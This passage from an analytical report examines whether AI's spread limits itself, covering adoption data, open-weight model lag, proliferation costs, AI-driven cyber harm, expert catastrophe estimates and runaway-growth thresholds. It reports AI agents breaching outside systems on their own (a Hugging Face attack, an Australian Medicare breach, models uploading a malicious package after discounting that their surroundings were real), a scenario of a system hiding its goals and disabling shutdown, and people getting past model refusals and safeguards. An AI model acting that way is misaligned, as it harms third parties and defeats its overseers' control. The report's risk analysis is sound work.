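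Some people thought it had already started to. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the same survey in which AI use by large companies seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later and found 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees using AI. Part of the rise came from a new question in November 2025, which asked about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services. But under the new question alone, large firms went from about 30% in February to about 40% in October. (The survey has since replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The first two readings under that wording, 24.2% and 25.0%, differ little from the last one before it.)

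Other counts are much higher because they cover different firms and define use more loosely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several. In September 2026, 55.9% of the American customers of the payments company Ramp paid for AI. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

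Adoption also reaches its ceiling sooner when it is defined loosely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries and found that 69% of firms use AI. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, executives' answers imply that only a net 4% of firms will start using AI in the next three years. Growth in this kind of measure will slow soon, because a firm counts as a full user however little AI it uses.

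The amount each person uses AI has no such ceiling, and it is growing much faster. Epoch AI has estimated that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year. If the number of users grows 1.4-fold, as ChatGPT's did, the average user must be using about seven times as many tokens as the year before. Microsoft reported in October that daily users of its Copilot assistant had increased more than fivefold, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026). Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers paying by use rose more than 75% in one quarter.

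Some professions have increased their use of AI within months. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, although mathematicians may also have become more willing to disclose it. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

### The argument that organisations adapt slowly

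In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case against a sudden transformation. They put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed manageable, and they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades.

Their argument divides the path from invention to impact into four stages, which Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate with language models. First come new methods, such as the models themselves. Companies then build products on them, such as code editors with AI. Early adopters learn to use the products, for instance to make simple apps. Finally, organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is often the slowest because many people have to change together. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century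 technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expect AI to have gradual effects even if its abilities keep improving rapidly. Many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, and that society will have many chances to intervene between the invention of a system and its effects.

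One of their own examples also shows how quickly a single product update can close much of the gap between model and product. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried one. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the right type of model automatically.

Data from 2026 support the claim about adaptation. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the Census survey, finds that 57% of the firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

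Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, calculates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Microsoft's figure for the whole world is far lower, so the 53% must describe places where AI is already common. Rapid adoption is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because buying a subscription is much easier than reorganising a company around it. Their prediction also covers decades, so a year and a half is too short to refute it. A better early test is the executives' forecast that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years. A much larger gain would count against slow adaptation.

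The research loop can continue even if the average firm adapts slowly, because it requires only a few AI companies to change how they work, and those companies adopt their own systems first. Claude, for example, already writes most of Anthropic's new code. Slow adaptation elsewhere would affect the investment loop more, because it would delay the revenue that pays for chips.

Criminals also don't have to retrain staff or wait for a regulator. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, observes that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Slow institutions may therefore delay the benefits of AI, including better defences, more than they delay attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, the ability to respond to harms that nobody foresaw. This is sensible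 advice, but it relies on institutions adapting in time, and they themselves argue that institutions adapt slowly.

Inertia does not meet the strict definition of a self-limiting force, because the spread of AI doesn't create it and tends to reduce it as products improve and people gain experience.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Proliferation depends on how good open-weight models are, because anyone can download them. Epoch AI measures how long they take to match closed models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, a gap of 8 points. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

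For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from China, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later, about 8 points above Kimi. Kimi's score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so it may have been more than eight months behind or almost level. Because the estimate for a single model is this uncertain, only an average over several models is informative.

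In recent models, each doubling of METR's time horizon has corresponded to a gain of about six index points. An open-weight model that trails the best closed model by 8 points can therefore handle tasks about 40% as long. If progress at the frontier speeds up and the lag in months stays the same, this gap in ability will widen.

In cybersecurity, the gap is somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had found lags of six to ten months in 2025, so open-weight models had caught up somewhat.

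Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in October. Single tests can be misleading. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on a test of building attacks from such flaws.

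All of these estimates measure the lag from public releases. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months and have much better models in-house. Their technical lead is therefore longer than these estimates suggest. The measured lag is still the relevant one for the proliferation of abilities the public has already seen. Defenders get no extra warning from a model its developer keeps secret, unless the developer shares it with them.

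### How an ability becomes cheap and common

An ability spreads further when its price falls. AISI compared costs on tasks that both an open-weight model and an older closed model solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 |

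In the first pair, the price fell by a factor of 2.5, equivalent to halving every three months. In the second, it fell 45-fold. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and part of the difference may come from companies' different profit margins. But the pairs do show that catching up and getting cheaper can happen together.

Distillation can shorten the lag. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. A short training run can then give the new model some of the abilities that were expensive to develop in the stronger one. The method needs a stronger model to copy, so it can help a developer catch up but not take the lead. It also links the spread of AI to more users with its spread to more developers, because a company that sells access to more people gives more of them the chance to collect its model's answers.

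It is unclear how much of the open-weight models' progress comes from distillation. Interconnects discusses other explanations for how Chinese developers keep pace, especially their speed of release. If distillation were the main cause, open-weight models should fall further behind when leading companies keep their best models from the public, because other developers could not distill them.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. As AISI explains, people can copy the files, share them and run them where nobody is watching. The capabilities freely available to the public can therefore grow but not shrink. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because people with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

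Lag and price together decide when a given group of people can use an ability without anyone being able to stop them. Suppose that a closed model can do a certain job for $1,000. That is about what GLM-5.3 needed to build a working attack on a version of the Firefox browser in a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe. A person with a budget of B dollars needs an open-weight model that can do the job, and also a price of B or less. If L is the lag in months and h is the number of months in which the price halves, the wait is whichever of these is longer:

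L or h × log₂(1,000 / B)

To fit a budget of $100, the price must fall tenfold, which takes 3.3 halvings. If the price halves every six months, the wait is 20 months, even if an open-weight model becomes available after six months. The table lists the wait in months for other cases.

| Budget | Lag 6, price halves every 6 months | Lag 12, price halves every 6 months | Lag 6, price halves every 3 months | Lag 12, price halves every 3 months |
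|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| $400 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| $100 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| $10 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

How soon someone can use a model to do the job depends on the lag if they have plenty of money, and on the price if they have little. Doubling the lag would keep the job from a well-funded criminal group for another six months, but would make no difference to someone with $10. Faster price cuts would bring in many more people without helping the richest actors. The calculation assumes that the person has the skill to use the model, but that skill matters less as models do more of the work themselves.

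### What could slow proliferation

A downloaded model is of limited use without chips to run it, and chips are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Concentration has risen as AI has grown, probably because the richest companies can outbid others for scarce chips.

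The spread of AI comes closest to limiting itself through the supply of chips, because demand for AI makes them scarce and expensive. This limits how many actors can train a leading model or run thousands of copies of one, but it does much less to stop someone from running a few. Cloud companies rent out the chips they own, and in 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

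The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese open-weight models have still stayed within months of the frontier, although the lag might have been shorter without the controls. How strict the controls are depends on political decisions. In 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, then allowed them again a few months later. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chips, which would make the controls less effective over time.

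**Bans on particular uses.** The European Union has prohibited a few uses of AI since February 2025, including social scoring, in which authorities or companies rank people by their behaviour. Such a ban can change what law-abiding organisations do, but it doesn't reduce the number of capable models. Governments can also lift bans quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and the service was back within a month. As AI spreads, more people may call for bans, but more people and companies will also depend on AI and oppose bans.

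**Restricted release.** Some American companies have slowed the release of models that are good at hacking. Z.ai also delayed the public release of GLM-5.3, by about two weeks, for more security checks and at first limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA. Developers have more reason to be cautious as their models become more dangerous, but they also have strong reasons to publish. Z.ai's share price rose more than 2,000% in the first half of 2026 as its previous model attracted attention.

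Voluntary restraint becomes less reliable as the number of capable developers grows, because a single release is enough to make an ability public. Suppose each developer independently has a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model. The chance that all of them hold back is 73% with three developers, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. This restraint therefore weakens as AI spreads, when in a self-limiting process it would strengthen. A binding rule for all developers would help more than separate promises, but The Next Web reports that even the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk leave out open models.

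## Whether growth has brought more harm

AI is spreading quickly, and developers' voluntary restraint weakens as AI spreads. This makes the world more dangerous only if people or AI systems do more harm as a result, or come closer to being able to. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so any trend has to be measured in smaller harms. Whether that trend matters depends on how smaller harms could lead to very large ones.

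### Three routes to catastrophe

In one route to harm, defences and institutions fall behind. Forethought asks readers to imagine the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, while people still think and negotiate at their usual speed. On that schedule, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a different and much riskier course. AI advisers might help, but Forethought expects human brains and institutional schedules to keep slowing decisions.

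Institutions can act fast when a single company controls a model, because the company can suspend access for everyone. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a case in which Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 that let the model search for security flaws. The US government stepped in, and Anthropic suspended access for all users because it could not tell citizens from non-citizens. The company then worked with the government on a system to block such attempts, and restored access on 30 June 2026.

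A second route is that more people gain the means of mass harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces a short path for biological weapons, in which a malicious person uses a model with dangerous abilities, a disease is released, and mass deaths follow. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) points out that pathogens have leaked even from highly secure laboratories, so more groups working on biological weapons would also mean more accidents. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, almost all AI leaders asked in private about their greatest worry name an engineered pathogen, though Axios calls this scenario plausible but not likely.

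AI systems could also do more than people can supervise. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its staff can check 10,000 of them, or 1%. If the agents' work grows tenfold and the staff doesn't, the share they can check falls to 0.1%. If one action in a million does damage, the number of damaging actions rises from one a day to ten. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but then people have to trust those systems. Forethought describes a worse case, in which a capable system hides its goals during training. By the time anyone finds out, it may have made many copies of itself and broken into the systems designed to shut it down.

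Bales argues that such harms could make each other worse. A cyberattack on hospitals, for example, would do far more damage during an epidemic. But Bales deliberately considers only what could go wrong, not benefits such as better cyber defence. The argument therefore makes a catastrophe of this kind plausible but does not establish how probable it is.

### How risk depends on the number of actors

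For the route through more actors, a simple formula shows what defenders have to achieve. Let N be the number of actors with access to a dangerous ability, p the chance that each of them tries to use it in a given year, and q the chance that an attempt succeeds. Then:

expected successful attacks per year = N × p × q

If actors behave independently, the chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − (1 − p × q)^N. This chance is almost equal to the expected number of successes when that number is small.

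Suppose 1,000 groups could attempt a catastrophic attack, each has a one-in-1,000 chance of trying in a year, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. The expected number of catastrophes that year is 0.01, so the chance of at least one is about 1%. Now suppose the number of groups doubles every year while better defences reduce q. The table compares three rates of improvement in defences.

| | Defences cut q by 30% a year | Defences cut q by 50% a year | Defences cut q by 60% a year |
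|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in year 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Risk in year 5 | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Risk in year 10 | 19% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years | 50% | 9.5% | 4.4% |

Even if defences cut the success rate by 30% every year, which would be a good record, the risk would still grow by 40% a year. Halving the success rate every year only keeps the yearly risk constant, which over enough years still makes a catastrophe almost certain. In the last column, the yearly risk falls fast enough that the total chance of a catastrophe never reaches 5%.

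Real actors differ from those in the formula. The first groups to gain an ability may be states, which have much to lose from using it, and later ones may include people with nothing to lose, so p could rise along with N. Outcomes are also linked. If one weakness lets a hundred groups succeed at once, attacks cluster, and the same expected number of attacks leaves more years without any. N can't double forever, but after ten years of doubling it is only 512,000, a tiny fraction of the number of people who use AI now.

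### Software flaws and the people who exploit them

Nobody can measure N, p or q for biological attacks. Cybersecurity has much better data, because defenders publish the software flaws they find and keep lists of the ones attackers have used.

Each published flaw gets a number in a public register called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150, according to a separate count. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Published flaws of high and critical severity have also increased. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 of them in June, more than three times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and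 exploit flaws by itself.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited should double too. At 1.4%, about 670 of the flaws from 2025 would be exploited and about 1,400 of those from 2026 so far. People often cite the steady share as good news, and it is in the sense that AI has not made the typical flaw more dangerous. If attackers had no use for the extra flaws, though, the share would have halved.

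Google's figures, which come from its own investigators, fit this reading. The first row of the table combines Cornelißen's total for 2025 with the 57,883 flaws listed for the first eight months of 2026 on Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard. The other rows are Google's averages, as reported in Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker knows about it.

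| Monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 4,000 | 7,200 | 1.8 times |
| Flaws exploited | 10.5 | 18 | 1.7 times |
| Zero-days exploited | 8 | 11 | 1.4 times |

The growth rates are more useful than the totals, because the totals depend heavily on who is counting. Google found 141 exploited flaws in eight months, while VulnCheck logged 495 in six, according to The Next Web. Zero Day Clock chooses not to divide exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so part of the growth in published flaws comes from a change in how flaws are recorded.

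Zero-days have risen least, and their number varies from year to year. Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*, reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Eleven a month would make about 130 in 2026, a third more than in 2023. Google thinks attackers gain more from flaws that are already public. When a company releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack users who have not yet updated. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the company's researchers as saying that AI may have made this comparison easier or more efficient than searching for new flaws.

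If so, finding and fixing more flaws helps attackers as well as defenders for a while, and the outcome depends on how fast people install the fixes. This is a small example of the route through slow institutions. The fixes are also slow to arrive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI showed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

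In July the evidence still favoured the sceptics. VulnCheck had identified 1,061 flaws that people credited AI with finding, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". But the flaws were recent, so attackers had had little time to exploit them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in spring. That is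 roughly eight times the spring rate, and AI may have played a part in many of the breaches.

The timing roughly fits the spread of open-weight models. These trail closed models in cyber ability by six to seven months, so they would have matched April's closed models at about the time attacks rose. But the British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In the formula, AI seems so far to have raised the number of attempts more than the chance that an attempt succeeds against a careful target.

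### Why ordinary people have not noticed

If attacks are rising, people should eventually report more of them. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September. Edelman reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one (*US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*).

This is consistent with the other figures. The September poll came before most of the autumn rise, and it covered the United States, not Britain or Japan. Its respondents were also individuals, while many attackers target companies and public bodies. Someone whose hospital or bank loses data may not hear of it for months, or at all.

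A poll can also miss a real increase. Suppose polls in June and September each reached 2,000 adults, about as many as in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), and 10% of the June respondents reported a recent incident. Chance alone could move the September figure by almost two percentage points. If incidents were tripling every year, roughly as the world's stock of AI compute does, the September figure would be about 13%, and the polls would probably detect the increase. If incidents were growing by 30% a year, it would be 10.7%, too small a rise to distinguish from no growth.

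Growth of 30% a year is close to the recent rise in cyber attacks. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) reports that organisations faced a record 1,968 attacks a week in 2025, 70% more than in 2023, which works out at about 30% a year. The polls are therefore evidence against harm growing as fast as AI, but they are compatible with harm growing steadily at 30% a year, which would double it in under three years.

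Most attacks on individuals also fail. In a survey of 4,682 American adults for Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), about nine in ten had encountered a cyberattack or digital scam, but only 17% had ever lost money to one. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) also found that 17% had been tricked out of money. Because attempts are already so common and so easy to ignore, AI could multiply them without producing many more victims, and it would do more damage by making each one more convincing.

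### AI agents that broke into outside systems

The cyber figures so far concern people who use AI, but in 2026 several AI systems also broke into outside systems without anyone intending it. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing planned and carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face on their own. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

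Anthropic disclosed four cases between the end of July and early September and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though they did not try to hide what they did.

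These cases did little damage, but they matter more than that suggests for judging whether lack of supervision could lead to catastrophe. In the Anthropic cases nobody wanted an attack, and the developer was watching more closely than an ordinary customer would, yet the models still got out. On the other hand, a test of hacking ability is where a model is most likely to hack something, so the cases are little evidence of how often an agent doing office work would do the same.

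Counts of such incidents can give a misleading trend. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The apparent peak in early summer could reflect reporting delays. News of the Medicare breach took about three months to reach the government, so a count made in October will miss many cases from August and September. A company that starts looking harder will also find more incidents even if its agents behave no worse.

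Another difficulty is that nobody publishes how much work the agents did. If their work grew tenfold in a year and incidents grew fivefold, each task would be half as likely to go wrong, but there would still be five times as many incidents. The rate per task shows whether developers are getting better at training agents, but the argument from growth to catastrophe depends on the total number of incidents, which shows how much harm the rest of the world has to deal with.

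Public databases add a further problem because they count news stories. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has a single entry for a worldwide rise in cyberattacks, although the trend involves a vast number of attacks. The entry's summary is labelled as written by AI. The monitor also includes warnings about the future, such as the one in OECD's *Five Eyes Agencies Warn of Imminent AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), in which the intelligence agencies of five countries said that AI could soon enable catastrophic attacks. A rising total in such a database shows at least that journalists and officials are paying more attention. Individual cases are most useful for showing that something can happen. Until 2026, for example, an AI agent breaking into a real company by itself was mostly a hypothetical worry.

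### Expert estimates of catastrophe

There are no cases of harm on the largest scale to count, so researchers ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent exercise, with 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

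Experts who knew the field estimated how likely each of 24 types of risk was to cause each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The probabilities for each risk added up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts made one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and another assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

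| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changed, and none fell below 5% even with practical efforts. The percentages can't be added up because one event could count under several categories.

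These numbers are easy to misread because either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion would count, and the loss, though terrible, is far more likely. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of the gap between the survey and tournament estimates comes from these different definitions. Some of it probably comes from differences between the participants, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with a good track record do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

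A narrower study avoids some of these problems by focusing on one event and one cause. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong track records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The typical expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Over ten years, these annual risks imply a 3% and a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic.

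Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests showed that a model from OpenAI had already reached it by spring 2025. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

The yearly risk has not necessarily been 1.5% since then, because the experts were imagining a world several years away, in which AI would probably have advanced in many other ways too. If they had known how soon a model would pass the test, some might have decided that the test was easier than they thought, and that passing it meant less. Answering questions about laboratory work is also different from doing it. The study is better evidence about whether risk rises or falls, and about which safeguards experts believe in, than about the exact level of risk.

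Too little time has passed to correct these estimates from experience. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, the chance of two years without such an epidemic would be 97%, compared with 99.4% if the risk were 0.3%. Two years without one are therefore almost no evidence either way. It would take about 60 such years to double the odds of the lower figure over the higher one.

### How closely harm has followed growth

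Measured harm has risen with AI, but more slowly, which gives some support to the claim that danger rises with AI. Attackers exploited about 1.7 times as many flaws a month in 2026 as in 2025, while the stock of AI compute roughly triples each year and demand for tokens grows about tenfold. Among American adults, there was no increase in measured harm by September. The main exception is the breach reports from Japan, which cover only a couple of weeks.

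Part of the reason may be temporary. In 2026 the companies that first had AI with the strongest hacking abilities limited access to it and used it to repair important software. That head start lasts only until open models catch up, and the backlog of unrepaired flaws suggests that defenders have not made full use of it.

Another, more lasting reason for optimism is that repaired flaws stay repaired, and a program has a limited number of flaws that an attacker can use. If AI finds them faster than programmers write new ones, software could end up safer than it was before AI, even with many more attackers.

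A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Biology will have nothing as fast in the near term, because developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. The fact that computer defences have held against a growing number of criminals is therefore weak evidence that the world could cope if as many people could make a dangerous virus.

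## Thresholds for runaway growth and whether they have been crossed

Harm from AI has so far grown more slowly than AI itself. That record would be a poor guide to the future if AI growth began to behave differently past some point. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and the British prime minister warned that a tipping point could be near. Such statements can refer to very different things.

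### Three sorts of threshold

A *self-sustaining point* is the point at which a feedback process starts to sustain itself, as the Chicago pile did when its multiplication factor reached one. AI software would pass such a point if AI did all the research and the returns to software research exceeded one. A *danger level* is an amount of ability that would let people or AI systems cause a catastrophe. A *policy line* is a threshold that a company or government chooses in advance as a signal to act.

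Dangerous capability, self-sustaining growth and legal limits on training compute are separate thresholds. At one hypothetical company, people do all the research and progress is steady, but the newest model can guide a science graduate through making a chemical weapon. That model has reached a danger level without any change in how AI grows. At a second company, AI improves chess programs faster and faster without human help. The process sustains itself, but the programs can only play chess. A third company uses enough compute to cross a legal limit on training, but the resulting model is useless.

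People often merge the idea of AI research that needs no humans with the idea of accelerating progress. Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compares nuclear criticality to the moment when a model no longer needs humans to train a stronger successor, and says that "once lit, it does not stop." But progress could still slow down without human help if the returns to AI's research were below one. Progress could also accelerate while people still did part of the work.

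### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from human evolution that AI could cross a threshold nobody sees coming. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement on critical thresholds, they point out that a human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, with no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. A series of small changes therefore produced an enormous difference in ability, and the same could happen with AI.

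They add that nobody knows which change mattered. It may have been language, abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. AI might lack only long-term memory or might need an entirely new design, so they conclude that nobody can say how close it is to such a threshold.

The simplest version of the argument, in which size alone matters, has already failed a test. By the supplement's figures, models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, or about five fourfold increases in four years. The models became far more useful, but none of these increases started runaway growth.

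The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" that useful AI abilities should appear early in weak forms and improve gradually, because developers aim for them directly. Evolution, by contrast, did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so those abilities could appear suddenly as a by-product of something else. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that Christiano considers a runaway possible but a slow increase more likely, which could give people time to intervene.

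A modest improvement in AI could suddenly make AI research much faster if it removed most of the remaining human work. Under Amdahl's law, research can go at most ten times faster when AI instantly does 90% of the work, but up to 100 times faster when it does 99%. Other limits, such as compute for experiments, might still hold progress back.

### What not knowing the location implies

No observation can refute the claim that a threshold lies somewhere ahead, because its defenders can always say the threshold is further away. The claim becomes testable when someone specifies where the threshold is or how crossing it would cause runaway growth. For example, someone who predicts runaway software progress once AI does all the research would be wrong if AI did all of it and each doubling of software efficiency still took longer than the last.

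A threshold can justify caution even if nobody knows where it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a threshold lies within the next ten doublings of AI's contribution to research, with each doubling equally likely to cross it, and a 50% chance that none exists. The next doubling then has a 5% chance of crossing it. After five doublings without runaway growth, the chance that the threshold exists has fallen to 33%, but the chance that the sixth doubling will cross it has risen to 6.7%.

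This result depends on the threshold lying within a known range. If each doubling instead had a one-in-ten chance of crossing the threshold, if one exists, regardless of how many doublings came before, the risk at the next doubling would fall to 3.7% after five without a crossing. There is some reason to expect a limited range for the research loop, because AI cannot do more than 100% of the research. If automation produces a runaway, the threshold must lie between the share AI does today and 100%.

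### What the policy lines measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a line for automated AI research. A model can cross it by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The company can also cross it through the pace of progress, if three conditions hold:

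- Anthropic observes or expects AI ability to improve twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- AI's work on research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

At twice the normal pace, AI would make two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make training nine times as powerful. At twice the pace, training would become 81 times as powerful in a year.

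A July revision clarified that a steady or slowing pace of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. A company could therefore hand nearly all its research to AI without meeting the threshold, as long as the remaining problems became hard enough to cancel out the gain. That is reasonable for detecting runaway growth, but the same company might already have lost much of its ability to supervise the research. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

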